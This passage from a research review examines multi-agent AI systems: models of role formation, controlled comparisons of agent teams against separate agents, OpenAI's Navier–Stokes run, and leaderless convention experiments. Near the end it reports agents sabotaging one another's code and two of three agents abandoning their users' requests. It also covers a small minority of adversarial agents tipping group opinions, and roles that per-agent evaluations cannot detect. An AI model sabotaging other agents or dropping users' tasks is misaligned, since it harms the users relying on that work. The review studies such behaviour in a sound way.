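If α is above 1, a slight advantage over chance grows from layer to layer until it reaches a ceiling. Otherwise, a tall enough tree ends up no better than a coin toss. For groups of three with r = 0.1, the threshold is a misreading rate of about 15.5 per cent. Starting from voters who barely beat chance, the tree eventually reaches 84 per cent accuracy at a misreading rate of 12.5 per cent, but loses the voters' initial advantage at 17.5 per cent.

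However, the eventual result may appear only with a great many agents. A tree of threes with ten layers needs 59,049 voters. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, the tree will be right about 52.3 per cent of the time at the lower misreading rate and 50.6 per cent at the higher one. The mathematical transition is perfectly sharp, but a group of any realistic size would show only a gradual change near the threshold.

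Liu and colleagues also compare the tree with a single agent that has the same total budget. The tree performs better only if its edge grows faster with the number of voters than the single agent's edge grows with extra computing. Layers are useful only because an agent's context is finite, and they would bring no advantage if one agent could read all the votes at once. The evidence comes from simulations that share the model's assumptions. The tree is also a directed team, since somebody has to build it.

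### The role-differentiation model

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) presents a model in which agents sort themselves into roles with no one directing them. Puelma Touzel offers it as a possible mechanism for the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

The model starts from a game in which two agents meet and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3, but either could have done better by going. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Two agents that want to edit the same file are in roughly this position. Agents with nothing to tell them apart end up in effect tossing coins, and average 2.5 each. Agents that always take opposite roles average 4, so roles can raise the average by up to 1.5 per meeting.

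The agents need some signal of who should go. In the model, each agent has an identity, a set of numbers that records how it has acted in different kinds of situation. Its actions add to the record at a rate β, and the record fades at a rate γ. Random noise also changes the record, so no two agents are quite the same. When two agents meet, each gets a reading of the difference between their identities, with noise of size σ. An agent goes if it reads itself as the higher, and otherwise defers.

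Two other variables, agents' resources and the strength of schemas, change more slowly. Agents accumulate resources when they coordinate well. Each kind of situation has a schema, a convention about which differences between agents matter there. A schema's strength, u, grows when agents differ in the way it prescribes and those who differ most are also rich in resources, and fades otherwise.

Together these make a loop. An agent that happens to have gone slightly more often than the others is slightly more likely to go next time, while its partner is more likely to defer, and this widens the gap between them. Fading closes the gap again. When the agents are still nearly alike, an agent's difference x from the average changes at the rate

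dx/dt = −γ(1 − Λ)x + noise

and Λ, the loop gain, is a product of four factors:

Λ = (2β/γ) × η × ((1 − c)/σ) × u

The first factor is how well identities persist. The second, η, is how well an agent infers its role from noisy readings. The third is the quality of the channel, which depends on c, the correlation between the identities of agents that meet. c is 0 if agents meet at random and close to −1 if a matching rule pairs the highest-standing agents with the lowest. The last is the strength of the schema.

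If Λ is below 1, differences between agents disappear and the agents remain interchangeable. If Λ is above 1, the differences grow until the population splits into agents that mostly go and agents that mostly defer.

### Crossing the threshold without changing the agents

Whether a population crosses the threshold depends only on the product Λ, so an operator can move it across without changing any agent. If Λ is 0.8 with random pairing and the operator halves the noise with which agents see one another's records, Λ rises to 1.6 and roles form. Pairing high with low instead of at random would also double Λ, because 1 − c would rise from 1 to 2. Puelma Touzel concludes that "per-agent capability evaluations will not detect it". This is true within the model, since tests of each agent before and after the change would give the same results.

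However, better pairing can at most double Λ. For a schema of strength 1, no pairing rule will produce roles if η is below σγ/4β. Puelma Touzel calls this a cognitive floor that orchestration cannot make up for. It seems possible to lower the floor, though, because σ, β and γ are mostly properties of the platform, and an operator who halves the noise also halves the floor. In the model, η depends only on T, the number of readings an agent averages before it acts, and is not a measure of general intelligence. It equals √(T/2π), so an agent can double it by taking four times as many readings.

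When there are several kinds of situation, each schema has its own threshold. If three unrelated schemas have strengths of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, then as the channel improves, their roles appear when the product of the other factors reaches 1, 2 and 4. An observer could project this regular sequence forward. If all three have strength 1, their roles appear together, with no earlier step to learn from. If one schema is strong and many others are equally weak, there is an early split, and the rest follow all at once after a long quiet period, during which an observer could easily think the process had finished.

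Crossing the threshold need not produce a large gain immediately. With fixed schemas, the split between roles widens continuously from zero as Λ rises past 1, so agents at Λ = 1.01 earn only slightly more than agents at 0.99. The slower variables can make the change more abrupt. Once a schema passes a certain strength, agents profit from it and their resources strengthen it, so it keeps growing until it reaches a ceiling. A schema that starts just below that strength fades away, so a small difference in starting conditions can lead to a large difference later.

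Random differences between agents take longer to die away as the system approaches the threshold, which gives some warning. Their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), so at Λ = 0.9 it is ten times what it would be with no feedback. An observer could in principle use this to forecast which roles will emerge, but would need to know the agents' identities and have enough agents to measure small differences between them.

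### What the model assumes

The results hold for a very large population whose members constantly meet new partners rather than working in fixed networks. The model assumes that agents present their records truthfully and act on their best reading of the signal. The list of schemas is fixed, so agents can strengthen or abandon a convention but can't invent one. Puelma Touzel sets the ceilings on schema strength rather than deriving them from the model, and warns that language models depart from rational choice in ways the theory doesn't capture.

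The assumption about payoffs is probably the most important for capability. Taking opposite roles must increase agents' payoffs, and in this game it raises the average from 2.5 to at most 4. This is a worthwhile gain in efficiency, but it doesn't enable the agents to do anything new. To produce success at tasks no agent could complete alone, the model would need something like the five-step chain, with stable roles helping agents check and pass on each other's work. The claim that a population with roles would develop general ability is an interpretation of the model and doesn't follow from its equations.

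Puelma Touzel simulated those equations, in one case with 2,500 artificial agents, but did not test the model on real AI agents or report the loop gain on any real platform. Puelma Touzel mentions the message board that OpenAI's agents built as an example of agents seeking ways to coordinate, and assumes that such behaviour would provide the signals that roles need.

It does describe a test in which researchers would give language-model agents persistent memory and tasks where identical actions interfere with each other. They would control how clearly each agent can see its partner's record, and log every meeting. They could then estimate the threshold while the agents were still interchangeable, slowly make the records easier to see, and check whether roles appear at the estimated threshold.

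## Experiments comparing agent teams with uncoordinated agents

Several research groups have measured how contact between real AI agents affects their performance. A fair comparison with the uncoordinated baseline needs the same model, tools, search area, number of agents and total tokens. Few experiments meet all five conditions, and the results depend a good deal on which one they miss.

### What has to stay the same

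In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sent several others to search the web in parallel. The system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's own test. But Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in scores on a web-browsing test, and that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. So the team may have done better mainly because it used more tokens.

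Other differences between the team and the separate agents can mislead in the same way. If the team is allowed to search a wider area, its extra finds may come from that. If it has a better model or an extra tool, the experimenter may wrongly attribute the improvement to contact between agents. Prompts matter too, because instructions for working together often include good advice, such as to try something the others haven't tried, and separate agents could follow a version of it.

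The experimenter also has to decide how to score agents that work separately, because ten of them produce ten answers, while a team usually produces one. Taking the best of the ten assumes that a reliable checker can identify it. Pasting all ten together without comparing them makes the separate agents look worse than they are.

Experiments can rarely give a team and a set of separate agents equal amounts of every resource. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that can differ: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Under the paper's rule, a team's win counts as a gain from coordination only when the separate agents had at least as much of the resources being compared as the team did, and a failure to win counts against the team only when the separate agents had no more than it did. The paper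 treats any other result as inconclusive.

### Anthropic's search for software flaws

By this rule, Anthropic's search for software flaws does not settle the question, because the forum group used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, while the separate agents used 6.5 million to find 21.

The agents in the forum group reviewed one another's findings, and an arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. Anthropic describes these checks only for the forum group, so the findings in the two totals may not have been checked in the same way. The choice of model also made a large difference. The forum group found 41 flaws when it used Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview.

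About half of the 266 flaws were in the core directories, the only area open to the separate agents. Anthropic says the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw there, but this may understate the group's efficiency because it counts all 27 million of the group's tokens, including those used elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens the group used on the core code, but if it was half, the group found about ten flaws per million tokens there, compared with three for the separate agents.

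The group had another advantage because its members could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. This advantage didn't depend on contact between them, and a separate agent with the same freedom might also have skipped the difficult sections.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The separate agents therefore found nine that the group missed, and the group found about 120 in the core code that the separate agents missed. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish there are in a lake. If the two searches had each sampled the core flaws at random, the total number would be about

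133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 230

The true number is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the easiest flaws. The separate agents still had many flaws left to find when they stopped. If they had continued at the same rate to 27 million tokens, they would have found about 87, compared with the group's 133 in the core code. The group would then have found about 1.5 times as many flaws as the separate agents, rather than 13 times as many.

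### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on one another, since a flaw that one agent misses doesn't harm another's work. Agents developing software depend on one another more, and Anthropic's groups found this work much harder. In the game-building project, groups of 10 to 80 agents shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the project with five models and measured the share of proposed code changes that made it into the program and how much the agents worked on the same files.

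For each agent, the second measure averages the share of each file that other agents wrote, weighting each file by the share the agent itself wrote. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.18, and an agent that shares no files scores 0.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files, so their changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

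These figures measure wasted work, not how much the agents gained by coordinating. Anthropic does not report any games made by agents working separately, and the teams' games were so poor that a comparison might not have meant much. But the differences between models suggest that findings about how well agents coordinate can go out of date within one or two model generations.

### One agent or several, with the same budget

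A company with a fixed budget may mainly want to know whether to use one agent or several. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, the agents debated as peers. The third had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, and the fourth combined a lead agent with some contact between peers.

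The average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks were as follows. (Some figures for separate agents are approximate, worked out from the reported percentage changes.)

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Peers | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | 32% |
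| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which were done at a computer's command line, separate agents scored 35.0 per cent, a single agent 34.4 per cent and a team with a lead agent 27.8 per cent. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where they improved on a single agent by 80.8 per cent. The work divides naturally. One agent can follow the news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Teams did worst on planning. A single agent took three turns to make a wall in Minecraft. It looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

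The table also compares peers with separate agents, which comes closer to measuring the coordination gain. Peers beat separate agents in every row, by 5 to 16 percentage points, even on planning, where a single agent beat both. So dividing a small budget among several agents often lowered scores, and contact between the agents recovered part of the loss. The gap between peers and separate agents probably overestimates the coordination gain, though, because the separate agents' outputs were joined together without choosing between them, which wastes the best ones.

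The budgets were also not fully equal. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens and the number of steps, but in their figures a single agent achieved nearly three times as many successes per token as the peers, at almost the same overall success rate. The peers must therefore have used nearly three times as many tokens in total. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the teams' losses on planning and software repair are convincing, since they lost despite using more tokens. The large gain on financial analysis could still come from the extra tokens.

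Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. It did not hold on the office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9 per cent and agents working as peers still did slightly better. The threshold comes from a statistical interaction that Kim and colleagues treat only as a directional pattern after accounting for having just six sets of tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single agent using a newer model may now exceed the threshold on many of these tasks.

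### Equal thinking, debate and placebo messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens more strictly. Their questions required linking several facts, and they compared a single agent with five kinds of team, each under the same cap on thinking. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the results were:

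| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Separate agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens to share, agents that debated scored more than five points higher than separate agents, but lower than a single agent that did all the thinking. With 10,000 tokens, the differences almost disappeared. The teams' lead at 100 tokens probably means little, because agents produced hardly any useful reasoning with so few tokens.

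Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can read, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader would always prefer the original.

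The inequality assumes an ideal reader, and real models aren't ideal. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent a team that worked through the question in steps did better. The inequality also assumes that one agent can have all of C, so it gives no reason to prefer a single agent when the material is too long for one context or when agents have access to different things.

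Other published comparisons had similar results. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several separate attempts combined, usually by a vote. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than this kind of baseline or one with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this isn't a fair sample of the field.

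Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. On multiple-choice questions, three rounds of debate scored 56.7 per cent and used about 19,600 tokens. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 per cent and used about 14,000 tokens. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

A second test divided the relevant facts among the five agents. Debate scored 18.2 per cent, while a vote among separate answers, using nearly the same number of tokens, scored 1 per cent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a placebo, in which each agent received messages from a debate about a different question. It scored 24.8 per cent, about what agents would get by guessing among the four options. Without the placebo, the test would have shown only a 17-point gain from letting the agents communicate.

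The separate agents had mostly chosen a decoy favoured by the facts they all knew. Almost anything that made them reconsider would probably have raised the score, and real messages from peers who had chosen the same decoy did this less than irrelevant messages did. The placebo debate used about 50 per cent more tokens than the real one, so this comparison isn't perfectly matched either. Still, a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5 per cent, so the debating agents clearly failed to pool what they knew.

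### Long tasks with a score to beat

Contact between agents looks much more useful in two studies from autumn 2026, which gave agents hours or days to work and, on most tasks, a way to measure their progress.

The first experiment, in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), gave identical agents a shared directory but no roles or leader. The agents kept a common log of findings, failures and the best scores so far. One task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0 per cent of games on average, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2 per cent. It took 33 separate agents to match the team.

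On one game, LP85, single agents failed in all 64 separate attempts, but teams of five solved it in 65 per cent of 20 trials. This is a capability jump by the earlier definition. A single agent might still succeed occasionally, but 64 failures are hard to reconcile with a success rate above about 4.6 per cent. Even at that rate, five independent agents would solve the game only 21 per cent of the time, and ten would solve it 37 per cent of the time.

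Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. But to match the teams' overall solve rate, separate agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. This satisfies the rule about direction, because the baseline had more tokens and only matched the teams. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better, presumably because the benefits of working as a team hadn't yet made up for the tokens used to communicate.

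Most of the gain came from four of the 25 games, of which LP85 is the most striking. Communication improved the furthest level reached on 18 games and reduced it on seven. The prompt also asked team members to claim different approaches before starting and to keep some variation when they copied a peer. Testing separate agents with deliberately varied prompts, the second baseline suggested earlier, would show how much of the gain came from this variety alone. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so a result that is a jump for a team of one generation of models can be routine for a single agent of the next.

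The teams also did well on open-ended research problems. A team of four had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy, and produced one of 1,957 bytes. The best program from a separate agent was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. On a set of command-line tasks without a reliable score for partial progress, teams of two were no better than two separate agents. Park and colleagues conclude that communication helps when agents can tell whether a discovery is an improvement. Otherwise they may give up a better solution for a worse one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, by Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), supports this. Its self-organising teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their expert member's performance, even when told who the expert was, because they compromised instead of following the expert's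 view.

The second, larger study, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, completing a formal mathematical proof and a cybersecurity exercise. Agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, worked for 12 hours on most of them. Team members had a forum, which they could ignore, but no roles or manager.

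A team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues matched the number of agents and hours, but not tokens. Team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, so a team of ten used at most as many tokens as 22 separate agents.

Their results for 100 separate agents provide a stricter test. On four tasks the average team of ten beat the expected best of 100 separate agents, which had at least four and a half times as many tokens:

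| Task | Average team of ten | Best of 100 separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof (share completed) | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| Chip code, attention layer (calls per millisecond) | 13.12 | 11.83 |
| Chip code, vision network (speedup) | 6.74 | 6.29 |
| Structural design (stiffness relative to a reference) | 11.60 | 11.50 |

The last difference is tiny, but the first three are hard to explain by scale. On the attention-layer task, eight of the ten teams beat every separate agent.

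These gains were smaller with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ten teams of ten clearly beat 100 separate agents on two of eight tasks and slightly beat them on a third. On the formal proof, where the smaller model's teams had gained most, separate agents led by about a point. In the cybersecurity exercise, which has 16 milestones, ten teams of the smaller model reached milestone 7 on average and 100 separate agents reached milestone 6. With the stronger model, the separate agents led until both methods reached all 16, so switching models improved the result in this exercise more than adding a forum did.

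### How large a team should be

Given 100 agents, Wang and colleagues found that it is usually better to form several small teams than one large one. They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a_N

where μ is the average score, σ is the spread, and a_N is a number that grows slowly with N. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

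On one machine-learning task, separate agents scored 52.1 on average with a spread of 11.8, so the formula predicts a best score of about 81.7 among 100 agents. The measured best was 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, which gives a predicted best of about 92.1 among ten teams, compared with a measured 95.1. Contact between agents raised the average, and running ten teams kept most of the benefit of repeated attempts, which a single team of 100 would lose. The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks, but it works badly when many attempts fail or many scores are close to the maximum.

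On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both, ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 did worse than 100 separate agents. Large teams may converge too quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new solution within ten minutes, which spreads a good idea but ends the search for others. However, Wang and colleagues ran each team of 100 only once or twice, and a better forum might have helped those teams, since the index showed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones.

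Other studies also find that the gains peak in small teams. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, and found that one older model did best with seven and a stronger one with fewer. They estimate that doubling a team's size more than triples its total number of turns. In the software projects studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and coordination overhead grew in larger teams. The figure of eight is based on token use, not the quality of the software.

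The evidence on managers is mixed. A lead agent did best on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks and worst on their command-line ones. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager on three tasks, and the managed teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average forum team's 76.5. But this change both added a manager and stopped the other agents from talking to each other. Workers had to wait for instructions, and could learn of another worker's discovery only if the manager passed it on. A team with both a manager and a forum might do better.

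### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided agents into groups, and that agents could communicate within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to convert the proof into a form a computer could check. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000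 tokens.

OpenAI's staff did much of the steering. They gave some groups versions of the problem that would lead to a proof that solutions stay smooth, and others versions that would lead to a disproof. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts, and the winning group had this help.

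Together, the groups formed a directed team. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Much less is known about what happened inside a group. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 10,000 agents had a leader, who divided up the work, or how an agent decided which messages to read. The winning group might have organised itself, or it might have followed a structure that OpenAI built.

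Several things could explain the success. The model was, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it improved during the run. The budget was enormous. Staff chose promising directions and passed results between groups. Passing on the solution to the easier problem was similar to passing on a finished step in the five-step chain, except that people did it. Contact between the agents may also have been essential, or 10,000 separate agents given the same hints might have found the proof without it.

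OpenAI reports no run with separate agents, and one such run wouldn't settle the matter. If 10,000 separate agents with the same model, prompts and 130 billion tokens failed, there would be only one failure and one success to compare, and either could be luck. Several runs of each kind would be expensive, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". More practically, researchers could take a group of about 100 agents, like the one that solved the easier problem, and run it many times, with and without messages, on a range of unsolved problems of moderate difficulty. The two problems that OpenAI's agents solved would no longer be suitable, because the solutions are public and new models may have been trained on them.

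## Experiments on groups without a leader

The forum teams described above had no leader, but researchers had given them a shared task, a place to exchange findings and usually a score to beat. Other experiments remove most of this and have agents pick meaningless letters, guess numbers or vote on a decision. This makes it easier to see whether joint behaviour appears by itself and whether it achieves anything.

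### Settling on a shared name

In a naming game, two players each choose a word at the same time, and both score if the words match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game with groups of 24 language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. They each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five turns. Its prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a group, so the agents had no reason to aim for wider agreement.

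Groups settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, taking about 15 rounds with the three newer models. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Some of this agreement arose because the agents shared a model. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, but nearly every agent picked A on its first turn, so most would have matched without any contact. When the researchers offered ten letters that didn't include A, individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no measurable preference, so agents that never met would have matched about one time in ten. Different runs also ended on different letters, which a shared model alone can't explain.

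Some letters won more often than others, even when agents started out neutral. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is not statistically different from chance. Agents nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A difference between the two letters appeared on the third turn and was largest after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Overall, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time on that turn, and its lead grew with further play.

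Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might just be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. They showed the prompt to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating any choice that had worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this advice would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs match on different letters at first and each agent would stick to the letter that had worked for it. The models they asked also all assumed the game had only two players.

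The reply is convincing about how the groups converged. But the dispute matters less for judging what groups can do than it does for social science, because agents that learned to coordinate from textbooks are still coordinating.

### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines how the outcome depends on the number of agents. The game used pairs of words instead of letters. An agent with a memory of five turns can have only 1,365 different histories in this game. For each history, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. The simulations agreed closely with games between real agents.

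Larger groups were more predictable. In one case, single GPT-4o agents had no preference between two words, but groups of three settled on one particular word 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of a hundred 98 per cent, and groups of a thousand almost always. Someone who had measured the smaller groups could have guessed what the largest would do.

In one case, Llama agents preferred one of two words when tested alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so tests on groups of up to five would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

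Flint and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups as well as single agents. Their method also suggests that tests of single agents can help predict group behaviour, because they predicted what groups would do from the responses of one agent at a time. Asking an agent what it would do after every possible history reveals much more than asking only for its first choice. This is practical only when histories are very simple, because agents that exchange free text have far too many possible histories to test.

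### A thousand agents following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. Half the agents started with the letter k and half with z. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current letter, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and earned no points, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree.

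Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs within an average of ten choices per agent. Groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

For nearly every model, one formula describes how likely an agent is to choose k:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, and β is the "majority force", a number that depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, so the split stays the same. If β is 2, it joins the majority 69 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

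Complete agreement needs a stronger force in a larger group. When all the others agree, an agent chooses the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have less than one dissenter on average if

β > ½ ln N

which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which complete agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. (The evidence at that size is thin, since they timed only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.)

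These limits depend on how rarely an agent picks the minority letter when shown a nearly unanimous list. They rise with a model's score on a general knowledge test, but they measure consistency more than organisation. The study compares them with the roughly 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, advises caution about this comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

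The list is also why large groups had trouble here but not in the naming game. De Marzo's agents had to read the whole group's choices afresh each time, whereas an agent in the naming game remembers a few partners, and once everyone has converged, its memories all contain the same word.

### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25 per cent.

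The 2 per cent is a single agent in a group of 48. That group had settled on the letter its model tended to abandon, and its agents remembered three turns instead of five, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The size of the minority needed therefore depends mostly on how strongly the model already leans towards the alternative, and is a poor measure of how persuasive a minority is.

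Conventions about political and social questions can also flip. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They replaced m in the earlier formula with m + h, where h is the model's own bias. When β is large and h is small, a group can keep agreeing on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were in this range.

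In one run, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed their opinion. The ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones left. They had no memory of the episode, but kept the opinion because each was still reading a list on which nearly everyone held it. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents shifted the group only while they were present.

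De Marzo and colleagues warn that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can tip a population. That may be true of opinions close to the threshold, but the 35 agents added in the experiment made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group.

### Agreement and ability

The naming game counts as a success under the definition of coordination gain, because agents choosing among ten letters go from matching about one time in ten to matching nearly always. But matching is a task only when there are several agents, and a thousand agents that all choose the letter k can't do anything that one of them couldn't do before.

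Agreement may still be a useful first step, because agents that share work need conventions about where to put results and what to call them. These experiments show that agents can form such conventions without a leader. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Following the majority involves no division of labour or reasoning about what other agents intend.

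Conformity can also make a group less capable. Dolan describes a related experiment in which models had to say which of two lines matched a third. On their own, they were always right. When the prompt said that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. They did so more often if the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

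In an Anthropic experiment, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without saying that there were other copies. The agents quickly began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, though, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs the agents organised a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up their versions.

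Nobody had suggested the contest, so this is a fairly full case of decentralised coordination. Its benefit was to end a conflict that the agents would never have had if they had worked separately. Two of the three agents also abandoned their users' requests.

### Matching without contact

All of these experiments used copies of one model, and copies may make the same choices even if they never communicate. The 18 agents that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" are the simplest example. Anthropic also ran a writers' workshop without giving the agents any guidance on subject matter, and several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

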